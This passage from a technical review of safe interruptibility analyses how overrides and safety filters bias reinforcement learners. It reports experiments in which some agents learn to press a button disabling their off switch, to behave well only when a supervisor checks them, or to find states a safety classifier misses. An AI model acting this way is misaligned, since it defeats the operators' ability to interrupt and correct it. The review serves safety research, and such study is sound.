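and the reward $r_{t+1}$ depends on the action the agent really took, including a forced one. The researchers switched this feature off for that reason, after noticing that with three-step targets the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

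In the two-state example with $\theta=0.9$ and no exploration, the reward in $s_2$ averages 0.1, so going there has a two-step value of $1+0.5\times0.1+0.25\times1.8=1.5$, while staying is worth 1.8. Sarsa reaches the same values, and the bias is just as persistent here. A developer who adds uncorrected multi-step targets to a Q-learner to speed up training may therefore lose the guarantee without noticing.

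### What each learner tries to satisfy

Langlois and Everitt explain these differences by each algorithm's objective. Their model, the modified-action MDP, represents an override with a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can also represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

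An agent can avoid modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less of a hindrance, for example by disabling an off switch. Or it can change its policy so as not to trigger them, for example by behaving well whenever the supervisor checks. Which of these a learner will do depends on its objective:

- **Highest observed reward.** A learner that searches for the policy with the highest reward, as evolution strategies do, has an incentive to use both methods.
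- **The optimal-value equation.** Q-learning, whose equation leaves out the override, has no incentive to use either.
- **The value of the current policy.** Safe Sarsa has no incentive to use either method. Ordinary Sarsa takes account of modifications at future steps but not at the current one, so it will avoid certain states but won't disguise its policy.

Evolution strategies and both kinds of Sarsa count as on-policy here, yet they respond in three different ways.

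Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the Sarsa equations have no solution. An override replaces action 3 with a bad action, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes picks something else, action 3 has the highest value. Once the policy always picks action 3, its value drops to −0.8 and another action becomes better, so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values.

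Policy-gradient methods such as A2C fit none of these descriptions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early method of this type, on a choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with an override that favours actions to which the policy gives low probability. The evolution strategy learned to exploit the override and averaged 0.55. Q-learning always selected the best action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of this behaviour to future work, so their theory doesn't explain why A2C pressed the button.

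### Learning curves for two supervised tasks

In their main experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort, for a reward of −3.

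Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 100 times for 10 million steps. All 100 runs of a given learner ended with the same policy. The averages in the table follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of ending up in the other place.

| Learner | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward with supervisor | Average reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 |
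| Safe Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy behaves well only in the simulation, where the supervisor observes it. Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

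This experiment did record behaviour before convergence. All the table-based learners began with the intended policy, which chooses reality and completes the task, because the program broke ties between equal values in a fixed order. That policy earns an average reward of 1.8. As the Q-learning agent learned about the flaw, its reward under supervision fell from about that level to −2.6. Without the supervisor, the same change would have raised its reward to 2.8. Anyone who tested the policy only with the supervisor present would conclude that training had made it worse, although it had improved by the definition of safe interruptibility.

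Langlois and Everitt also repeated the off-switch test with table-based learners. They made interruptions depend only on the current state by having the override move the agent into an extra cell and hold it there. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa did not press the button, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy did. The paper is inconsistent about the training length (10 million or 100 million steps) and the number of runs per learner (10 or 15).

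The override in that cell always works, so the agent never tries another action there. This violates the theorem's condition that the agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, but Q-learning still reaches the right behaviour. A wrong value for the extra cell affects only the action that leads into it, and as long as the value isn't far too high, that action never looks better than walking on towards the goal.

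The off-switch experiment also measured how likely the policy was to disable the switch at different points in training, a much closer measure of the base policy than a reward curve. Learning rates of $1/n$ were "extremely slow" at spreading the negative value of an endless interruption to earlier states, so Langlois and Everitt used a constant rate of 0.1, which doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. With this rate, individual Safe Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies, and the average probability of disabling the switch rose again near the end. The researchers attribute the rise to this instability. For a learner that ignores interruptions, disabling the switch is only a short detour, so small errors in its values may change its choice. Two runs stopped at slightly different times could then leave one policy that disables the switch and one that doesn't.

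### Taking the interruption out of the learning signal

Another approach is to train on something other than the reward the agent collects while interrupted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions a proposal by Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, to continue the episode in simulation when an interruption occurs. The learner could then receive the data, including rewards, that it would have collected without the interruption. In principle, this fills in the missing data and removes the bias in the values, to the extent that the simulator matches the real environment.

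Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, replace the reward with a parent's preferences. The parent compares two actions or short clips of behaviour, and the agent learns directly to choose what the parent prefers. In the off-switch gridworld, they trained an agent with 50 such comparisons and then checked whether its most likely actions included pressing the button. Pressing the button was not among those actions in any of 100 repetitions, which, by the rule of three, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

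The result follows almost directly from the design. The parent was a program that always answered correctly and would never favour a clip in which the agent avoids an interruption. The agent had also learned to solve mazes beforehand, so the comparisons only had to teach it not to press the button. Frye and Feige checked the policy once, after the last comparison, so the test doesn't show whether the agent pressed the button earlier.

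A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to varying the rate of intervention. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without falling into the water. In unfamiliar surroundings it pauses and asks the parent to choose between two actions. The probability of asking is $p^f$, where $f$ is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. After five such questions, an agent with $p=0.5$ asks again about 3% of the time, and one with $p=0.99$ about 95% of the time.

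Frye and Feige trained 1,000 agents with each setting until their policies were optimal. The agents with $p=0.5$ fell into the water 15 times on average and needed 31 answers from the parent. Those with $p=0.99$ fell in 0.6 times and needed 49 answers. More intervention made training safer but required more feedback. The numbers don't isolate the effect of overriding an action, because each answer also tells the learner what to do. They also don't show what the policies were like before they became optimal.

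### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran a much longer test in *Trial without Error* (2017). They trained neural-network agents on three Atari games and treated certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. A classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over for 12 to 24 hours.

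The override replaced a blocked action with a safe one, such as "up" in Pong, and the agent also received a penalty. This differs from safe interruptibility because the penalty is meant to teach the agent to avoid actions that lead to an override. But Saunders and colleagues counted the agent's attempts at blocked actions, which show what its base policy would do if nobody blocked it.

In the human phase of the Pong experiment, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about 1 of every 166 observations. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, at around 200,000 frames, the rate was about 1 in 100,000. Few experiments have measured a base policy at different stages of interrupted training like this. The improvement would not have been visible in the executed policy, which caused no catastrophes at any stage.

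The attempts never stopped altogether. They continued at a rate of about one per hundred episodes, and Saunders and colleagues tested whether random action choice was to blame:

| Action choice | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random, according to the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent kept learning. The researchers conclude that the network was forgetting, because an agent that rarely attempts a catastrophe rarely receives the penalty for it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its policy's probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. A neural network can lose what it learned about one state while it trains on others, whereas a table keeps each entry until its next sample. The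 quality of the base policy therefore depends on exactly when training stops.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with the same kind of penalty but no blocking after the human phase. These agents are the closest thing to an uninterrupted control in these experiments, although a person blocked both groups at first. The researchers had considered that frequent blocking might make a game harder to learn by changing what an action appears to do. They found no sign of this, and the blocked agents improved faster and earned more reward. However, the override was still in place when the blocked agents earned that reward, so the result doesn't show how well their base policies would have played alone.

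In Road Runner, the problem appeared late in training, whereas a transient bias would have faded. An agent in this game can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The classifier was meant to prevent such deaths, and it did until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the classifier probably didn't recognise as dangerous. The death rate rose to 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. Correcting mislabelled training examples for 20 minutes and retraining the classifier reduced the rate to 0.0001.

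A test at 10 million frames would have shown no problem. The learner was A3C, a close relative of A2C, and its objective does not make it indifferent to an override. Longer training gives such a learner more time to find a way around the supervisor.

### Human takeovers on real robots

When a person helps train a robot, interruptions are often frequent at first and become rare as the robot improves, whereas in the theorems the interruption probability rises towards 1. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL. A person watches a robot arm, takes control with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or into trouble, and then lets it continue.

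Luo's team trained robots to insert memory cards, assemble shelves and flip objects in a pan, mostly in 1 to 2.5 hours per task. By the end of training, the robots succeeded 100% of the time on every task, while robots that only imitated human data averaged about 50%. The team considers the corrections crucial, especially for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch. These final results show that heavy early interruption need not leave a bad policy if the interruptions help and then become less frequent.

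HIL-SERL also has the main safeguard from the theory. The target for its value estimates is

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

where the next action comes from the robot's own policy, as in Safe Sarsa, and not from the person. The system also stores the action that the person actually carried out. With a table and enough data, takeovers would therefore leave no lasting bias.

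Luo and colleagues nevertheless warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success. They say this makes the value estimates too high, particularly early in training, and can destabilise training. They offer this as practical advice and do not report how large the error is or how long it lasts.

The cause is probably a lack of data about what the robot can do alone. Suppose it knocks a part out of place, and a person then takes 20 steps to fix the mistake and finish the task for a reward of 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the mistake appears to be worth about 0.82. If the robot could recover by itself only one time in ten, also in 20 steps, the true value under its own policy would be about 0.08. A table stores the value of each action separately, so actions the robot hasn't tried would keep their starting values. A network may give those actions high values because they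 resemble the person's successful ones.

HIL-SERL increases the person's influence through how it stores and samples data. It saves human corrections both in the log of the robot's training and in a separate store that contains only human data. Each training batch takes half of its samples from the log and half from the store. If a person controls the robot for 20% of the steps in the log, human actions make up 60% of the training samples, and the share stays above 50% even when takeovers are rare. As the operator steps back, the data used for the value estimates therefore change much less than the executed behaviour, which changes quickly.

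Later work treats the inflated values as a known problem. *ReF-HIL* (2026) notes that when a person rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the success can raise the estimated value of the robot's preceding mistakes. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating all steps of a successful attempt alike, whether the robot or the person was responsible for the success. One remedy, PACT, compares the estimated values of the person's and the robot's actions and lowers the targets for segments that look like mistakes. *ReF-HIL* adds a separate reference value learned from successful human experience because, according to the paper, PACT can still leave the human actions undervalued.

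Other systems include interruptions in the reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses the timing of interventions to shape the reward, and *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives a negative reward whenever an intervention begins. This is useful if the person steps in only when the robot is doing badly. But it deliberately trains the robot to avoid takeovers, so the robot's behaviour can't show whether overrides alone would have had the same effect.

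### The missing experiment

To measure the distortion directly, an experiment would have to train the same learner at several interruption probabilities, including zero, save its base policy at several points during training, and test each saved policy with the override and exploration switched off. None of the studies above reports all of these steps.

| Study | Interruption rate | When it examined what the learner would do by itself | Uninterrupted comparison |
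|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Fixed at 50% | End of training; reward curves throughout | None |
| Langlois and Everitt, off switch | Fixed | Throughout training | None |
| Frye and Feige, off switch | Fixed at 50% | After 50 comparisons | None |
| Frye and Feige, island | Several settings | Only when the policy became optimal | Agents that never paused to ask |
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | Blocking on or off | Early and late | Same penalty, but no blocking after the first 4.5 hours |
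| Luo and colleagues | Falls at the operator's discretion | End of training | Versions with parts of the system removed |

The matched pairs of drones that Conrad and colleagues flew don't fill this gap, because the interruptions came after training.

A study with the full design may exist elsewhere, and running one wouldn't take much work. Langlois and Everitt have published their code, which already saves policies throughout training. The two-state environment would be enough for a first test, because the earlier calculation predicts how the wait for the first useful sample grows with $\theta$, and checking that prediction would take minutes on a laptop.

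## What policy is left if training stops early, and what can improve it?

If training stops early, the base policy still makes some wrong choices. How much these hurt performance depends on whether the operator leaves the override on afterwards, because the same policy can do well with it on and fail with it off.

### Three ways to use a half-trained policy

If the interruptions cease, the base policy acts alone. Its shortfall from a given start is exactly

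$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[V^{*}(s)-Q^{*}(s,a)\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the return lost by making one wrong choice and then behaving perfectly. The average weights each state by the time the policy spends there without an override, but the training data were collected with the override active. In the corridor with $\theta=0.9$, the far room accounted for 0.3% of visits during training. Without the override, a base policy that walks forward spends 66% of its discounted time there, about 200 times as much. The learner's performance then depends on the states the override kept pulling it back from, where its estimates are poorest.

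If the interruptions continue as in training, the agent mostly stays in states it knows. A wrong choice in state $s$ takes effect only when the agent is free to make it, so the resulting loss is weighted by $1-\theta I(s)$. With $\theta=0.9$, this weight is 0.1 where the button is down. An action's value now also includes the effect of later interruptions, and by this standard a Q-learner's temporary bias can be an advantage. In the two-state environment with $\theta=0.9$, a half-trained learner that stays in $s_1$ receives a reward of 0.9 per step, while a fully trained one keeps going to $s_2$ and averages 0.55.

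*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and corrects it if it is unsafe. The paper calls it critical to keep the same filter after training, since the policy has learned to avoid unnecessary corrections. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter that permits enough actions doesn't lower the performance a learner eventually reaches. But this is another result about the limit, and the paper leaves the speed of convergence to future work.

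The pattern of interruptions may also change. If the operator stops guarding the dock and starts guarding an aisle, the robot can act freely at the dock, where it has little data, and the behaviour it learned in the aisle no longer suits the override. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a shield that restricts risky actions and changes during training as its model of the environment improves. Some updates temporarily reduced performance. In one case, the reward dropped at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the policy adapted. A policy that had stopped learning could not have recovered this way.

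### What happens without the override

Designers often expect to remove the override when training ends. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that a shield may be discarded once the learner has an optimal policy, but that keeping it is useful when the policy has no safety guarantee. If training stops early, the learner may not have reached an optimal policy.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested policies with and without their filter. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The filter simulated the next 20 steps and made the smallest correction that kept the drone within limits on position, speed and angle. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so following the path perfectly would break the limits. In the filtered runs, the learner also received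 a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
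| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The version that flew best with the filter was nearly useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 removed this dependence on average and lowered the score with the filter on by only about 3 points. Some flights still went badly without the filter, where the standard deviation was 50, compared with 14 with it. Every version broke the limits with the filter off, though less often with larger penalties. The first row shows the effect of a new pattern, as a policy that had never encountered the filter lost 22 points when the researchers added it.

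The dependence probably has a lot to do with which action the learner stored. PPO stored its proposed action with the outcome of the corrected action, so an unsafe proposal looked harmless. A Q-learner that records executed actions would not make this particular mistake. The penalty also works by teaching the drone to avoid corrections, and safe interruptibility rules out that kind of learning.

If the filter stays on, it can reduce the performance lost when training stops early. Ordinary training took 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as training with the filter and safe starting states. But each step with the full method took about five times as long in this simulation, so the benefit depends on whether training is limited by steps or by hours.

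Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a similar dependence in teams of simulated robots that had to cross an arena without colliding. In their method, a central filter corrected the robots' actions during training, so none collided. They compared soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy to choose actions that a value network rates highly, with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions the robots carried out. Some versions also learned to imitate the filter's corrections in artificially generated near-collisions. After training, the researchers removed the filter and ran 300 test episodes per version.

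| Training with three robots | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC and artificial near-collisions | 0% | 13% |
| IQL and artificial near-collisions | 0% | 7% |
| Artificial near-collisions only | 0% | 2% |

The robots trained with SAC alone all reached their goals in the three-robot test, so they had learned the task but not how to do it safely. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to many unsafe proposals leading to the same corrected action, which makes the value network overrate them. IQL avoids this problem, but its data still contain no near-collisions because the filter prevented them. With 16 robots, such situations are common and IQL fails too. (The switch from SAC to IQL changes more than the stored action, so the difference between 98% and 8% doesn't measure the effect of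 that choice alone.)

A penalty worked less well in the same three-robot setting than it did for the drone. Robots trained with a version of SAC that added penalties for unsafe behaviour still collided in 44% of episodes, and only 11% of the robots reached their goals. The penalty discouraged robots from approaching any obstacle or other robot, and every route through a crowded crossing comes close to one.

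### Why the moment of stopping matters

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch it to a different action. Suppose two actions have estimates of 5.00 and 4.99. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single target of 5.20 for the second action raises its estimate to 5.011 and makes it the greedy choice. Researchers call frequent switches like this policy churn. Each update to a table can change the greedy action in only one state, while an update to a neural network can change it in many.

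If the two actions are almost equally good, the change has little effect on performance. But in a state where the override nearly always acts, two estimates may be close only because the learner has hardly any data on either action, and their true values may be far apart. Updates elsewhere in the network can then reverse the choice, with no new samples to correct it. Two copies of a policy saved moments apart could behave alike in every state the learner visits often but differently in the ones it will enter once the override is gone. Langlois and Everitt saw the strategy switch back and forth in Safe Sarsa runs, and the Atari agents kept forgetting about catastrophes. Both results suggest that this risk is real, though neither study measured churn in rarely visited states.

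Value estimates can also deteriorate for longer. In *Guardian* (2025), a SAC learner with a shield improved at first, then collapsed partway through training as its value estimates became far too optimistic for actions missing from its data. Its average time to a first safety violation stayed as high as a stable learner's because the shield still blocked unsafe actions. An operator who used the safety record to decide when to stop training would have had no warning of the collapse.

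*Guardian* stabilises learning by making the update targets consistent with what the shield allows. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a related change to Q-learning, in which the target takes the maximum over permitted actions only. Both changes suit a policy that will keep its override. If the override is temporary, they make the learned values reflect its restrictions, and the learner loses the protection that Q-learning's ordinary maximum over all actions provides.

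The person who decides when to stop can also introduce an error. Suppose a policy succeeds in half of its test runs. A tester stops after the first run if it succeeds, and otherwise does one more and reports the average. The reported success rate is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5% instead of the true 50%. The estimate is too high because the tester stops after a lucky first run, so no later run can correct it. Nie and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction.

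Picking the best of several saved policies by test score also overestimates how well the chosen policy performs. If ten policies are equally good and each test score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score is about 15 points too high on average. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh runs removes this bias but uses some of the budget. An estimate with a guarantee that holds at every stopping time would also remove it. But fresh runs with the override still on only improve the estimate of how the policy performs with the override's help. If the override will be absent later, the policy has to be tested without it, in a simulator if necessary.

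### Getting more out of the existing data

Some remedies change how the learner uses the steps it has already collected. The most basic is to learn from the executed action. A Q-table's values converge to the right limit only if it does this, but the evidence for neural networks is mixed. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording an override: storing the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or the last two together. They tested five learning methods with ten random seeds each, on a simulated quadrotor and a pendulum.

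On the quadrotor, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Storing the executed action helped when the filter chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a random safe one, especially with PPO. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, and a random substitute is less likely to resemble an action from that policy. These learning curves compare the methods with the safety function on, so they don't show which method produces the best policy without interruptions.

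The learner could also drop the steps on which it was interrupted. If it keeps only uninterrupted steps, the probability it sees for next state $s'$ and reward $r$ is

$$P(s',r\mid s,a,\text{kept})=P(s',r\mid s,a)\;\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid s,a,s',r)}{P(\text{kept}\mid s,a)} .$$

The fraction is 1 if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on the step's outcome, as in the setting of El Mhamdi and colleagues. Their proof also requires that the learner receive a signal whenever any agent is interrupted. If every arrival in a state counts as interrupted, the fraction for that state is 0, and the learner treats that state as unreachable.

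Dropping steps is safe under the proof's assumptions, but it isn't necessarily useful. This removes the effect of other agents' interruptions on a learner that can't see their actions. A single Q-learner gets no additional free choices and loses the information those steps held about the forced action. If the button is always down and $\theta=0.9$, it discards nine steps out of ten. The paper doesn't test the method in an experiment.

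Another option is to replay rare steps more often, to keep a neural network from fitting mainly the states that interruptions lead to. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest favouring steps from periods when the agents have not been interrupted for a long time. They expect this to solve the problem but have not tested it. By contrast, when Gadipudi and colleagues train their policy on stored actions, they give extra weight to steps on which the filter intervened, so that the policy learns to imitate it. They tested this weighting only as part of their full method.

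Replay can correct the balance between states, but it can't replace missing data, as the corridor shows. With $\theta=0.9$, about 33 of every 10,000 steps in the training data would come from the far room. To match the time an uninterrupted robot spends there, each of them would need about 200 times the weight it would otherwise have, and those 33 samples would make up two-thirds of the total weight in the fit. If rewards in the room have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 33 samples has a standard error of about 0.17, however often the learner replays them.

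### Collecting the missing data

Optimistic initial values make the learner keep trying actions it has rarely carried out. As calculated earlier, this can prevent a Q-learner from avoiding interruptions, but it can also make the learner seek them. The number of attempts needed grows quickly with the number of untried actions. Suppose 100 state-action pairs start too high, each needs five uninterrupted samples to correct it, and $\theta=0.99$. The learner has to attempt these actions about 50,000 times, and the override stops it on about 49,500 of those attempts. With a neural network, the optimism may not last that long, because training on common states also changes the estimates for rare ones. None of the experiments discussed so far tested this remedy on an interrupted learner.

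Designers can vary the interruption policy. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a filter that always picks the nearest safe action makes the learner explore the edge of the safe range too much, and a fixed fallback action makes it try that action too often. Choosing a safe action at random spreads the data over all the safe actions, but it doesn't reliably improve results. A study of energy management that they review found better performance with a fixed fallback. Random choice also provides no data about actions that the override always blocks.

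Starting episodes in rarely visited states provides data about them more directly. With $\theta=0.9$, a robot that starts in the third cell of the corridor and moves forward reaches the far room once in ten attempts instead of once in a thousand. The experimenter could also place it in the room itself. For tabular Q-learning this doesn't change the final values, but it requires a simulator or someone who can put the robot there safely. The drone researchers instead began episodes only in states where the filter could keep the drone safe. This sped up learning and raised the return with the filter on, but it gave the drone no practice in recovering from worse positions.

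Gadipudi and colleagues avoid the danger by generating near-collisions artificially, so no robot has to enter one. For each configuration, the program gets a safe action from the filter and trains the policy to imitate it. This is the best tested of these remedies for the case where the override is removed. Besides running simulations, the researchers flew small drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

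They also prove how the remaining errors affect safety, for robots that control their velocity directly. Let $h$ be a robot's distance from a safety margin around an obstacle. The filter requires that $h$ shrink no faster than $\alpha h$ per second. If the policy exceeds this rate by at most $\bar\nu$ wherever it goes, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long the robot runs. With $\alpha=2$ per second and an excess of 0.1 metres per second, the robot enters the margin by at most 5 centimetres. If the margin is $\rho$ wide and the excess is $\nu$ in a given state, the probability of hitting the obstacle at any one step is at most

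$$\frac{C\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nu^2\bigr]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}.$$

The average is over the states used to train the policy on the filter's answers. $C$ is the largest factor by which any group of states is more common in use than in that training. An imbalance like the one in the corridor would make $C$ about 200. If training leaves out a state that the robot later enters, no finite $C$ exists, so the bound gives no guarantee. Generating the missing states for training keeps $C$ smaller.

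However, the method needs a filter that can compute a safe action for any situation, and a person with a stop button can't label thousands of artificial states. It also trains the policy to imitate the override, so it can teach the robot to avoid collisions but not to ignore interruptions. With imitation alone, the policy could not improve on the controller it copied. Giving more weight to the task reward raised the share of robots that reached their goals from 93% to as much as 98%, but also led to more collisions in larger teams.

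A final phase without interruptions would let the learner collect data under the conditions it will be used in. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention two earlier projects, on diesel engines and satellite docking, that aimed to phase out their filters during training. This phase is riskiest at the start, when the policy may depend on the override as heavily as the drone did. Removing the override gradually, in a simulator where possible, reduces that risk.

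The final phase may also have to be long. With a learning rate of $1/n$, which gives old targets as much weight as new ones, the two-state learner stops preferring $s_1$ only when new targets of 1.95 outnumber old targets of 1.45 by seven to three. A learner that was stuck throughout training would therefore need a final phase more than twice as long as all the training before it. Resetting the visit counts at the start of the phase would cut this to about 1,300 visits to $s_1$, however long the earlier training lasted. The convergence theorem allows this reset, but in a noisy environment the learner would lose the benefit of averaging its older samples.

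## How long can the distortion last, and does any finite-sample bound cover it?

A Q-learner updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action. If an override blocks the action, the time until the next update depends on how quickly the interruption probability $\theta$ rises towards 1 and how quickly the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ falls towards 0.

### How often the agent tries a blocked action

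Orseau and Armstrong prove that two pairs of schedules let the agent try every action infinitely often. One pair counts the visits to each state. After $n$ visits,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. Suppose the button is down on every visit to a state with $m$ actions, and take an action that neither the greedy policy nor the interruption policy ever picks. The agent carries it out only if the override fails, the base policy explores, and the random choice lands on that action. The probability of all this on the $n$-th visit is

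$$(1-\theta)\cdot\varepsilon\cdot\frac1m=\frac{cc'}{mn}.$$

With four actions and $c=c'=1$, a million visits produce an average of

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{1{,}000{,}000}\right)\approx3.6$$

tries. Without the override, the same exploration would produce about 500.

More training helps very little. Half of the 3.6 tries fall within the first 1,000 visits, and raising the average by one takes 55 times as many visits. Reaching an average of ten tries takes about $10^{17}$ visits. The agent also has about a 2.6% chance of never trying the action in a million visits, which would leave its estimate at the arbitrary starting value.

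The other pair of schedules, $\varepsilon=c/\log t$ and $\theta=1-c'/\log t$, uses the total number of steps $t$ across all states and changes far more slowly. After a million steps, the probability of taking the blocked action is $1/(4\times13.8^2)$, or about 0.0013 per visit. That is roughly 5,000 times the probability at the millionth visit under the square-root schedule.

But the agent also has to reach the state. The proof uses the diameter $M$ of the environment, which is the number of steps an agent needs on average to get between the two states that are furthest apart, if it takes the best route. It puts the probability of reaching a given state within $2M$ steps at no less than

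$$\frac12\left[\frac{cc'}{\log(t+M)}\right]^{4M}.$$

For $M=3$, $t=10^6$ and $c=c'=1$, this is about $10^{-14}$. (The true worst case is lower still, because the expression leaves out the chance of exploring with the right action at each step. With four actions, that divides it by another 4,096. The conclusion of the proof survives, since any fixed power of $1/\log t$ still has an infinite sum.)

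This is a lower bound for the worst case, in which both the override and the greedy policy move the agent the wrong way at every step. If the greedy policy already moves the agent forward through three guarded cells, the agent gets through if only the override fails three times in a row. After a million steps on the same schedule, this happens about once in 2,600 attempts.

### The price of each try

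The agent learns faster with a lower $\theta$, but only because it ignores the button more often. The table shows both effects for a state with four actions that the agent visits a million times, with the button down each time. The entries for the logarithmic schedule apply if the agent visits this state at every step.

| Schedule | $\theta$ at the end | Times the override failed | Tries of an action neither policy picks |
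|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$, $\theta=1-1/\sqrt n$ | 0.999 | 2,000 | 3.6 |
| $\varepsilon=1/\log t$, $\theta=1-1/\log t$ | 0.928 | 79,000 | 1,600 |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\theta=0.99$ | 0.99 | 10,000 | 250 |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\theta=0.9$ | 0.9 | 100,000 | 2,500 |

The 79,000 failures may be tolerable if the button keeps a robot from getting wet, but not if it stops a robot at the edge of a loading dock.

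The square-root schedule allows 2,000 override failures, but in nearly all of them the agent takes the action it already rates highest, because $\varepsilon$ has become tiny as well. If $\varepsilon$ fell as $1/\log n$ in the guarded state while $\theta$ stayed on the square-root schedule, the agent would ignore the button exactly as often but would try the blocked action about 44 times instead of 3.6. The base policy would still become greedy in the limit, so the convergence theorem would still apply. But the agent would act more randomly whenever the override failed, which is when the operator least wants it to.

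### How fast can θ rise?

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether $\theta$ could rise to 1 faster without losing convergence. For schedules that count visits to each state, a short calculation (not a published result) settles much of this question.

By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which their proof also uses, the agent tries an action infinitely often if the probabilities of trying it on successive visits add up to infinity, and only finitely often, perhaps never, if their sum is finite. The sum of $1/n$ is infinite, but the sum of $1/n^{1.1}$ is finite. Their schedules multiply to $cc'/(mn)$, which is right at the boundary between finite and infinite sums.

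Suppose a designer keeps $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$ and lets $\theta$ rise slightly faster, as $1-1/n^{0.6}$. The agent then tries the action 2.6 times on average over an infinite run, and in about 7% of runs it never tries it. With $\theta=1-1/n$, it never tries the action in half of all runs. In such runs the action's starting value stays in the table for ever, so a bias that would have been transient persists, even though the algorithm is Q-learning.

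The designer can let $\theta$ rise faster by making exploration decay more slowly. If $\varepsilon$ falls only as $1/\log n$, then $\theta=1-1/n$ is allowed, because the sum of $1/(n\log n)$ is still infinite. The answer to the open question is therefore yes in theory, but in practice an agent with four actions would try the blocked one less than once on average between the third visit and the millionth.

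If $\theta$ approaches 1 faster than this by any positive power of $n$, as with $\theta=1-1/n^{1.1}$, the override fails only finitely many times, and even an agent that explored at every opportunity could miss the action for ever.

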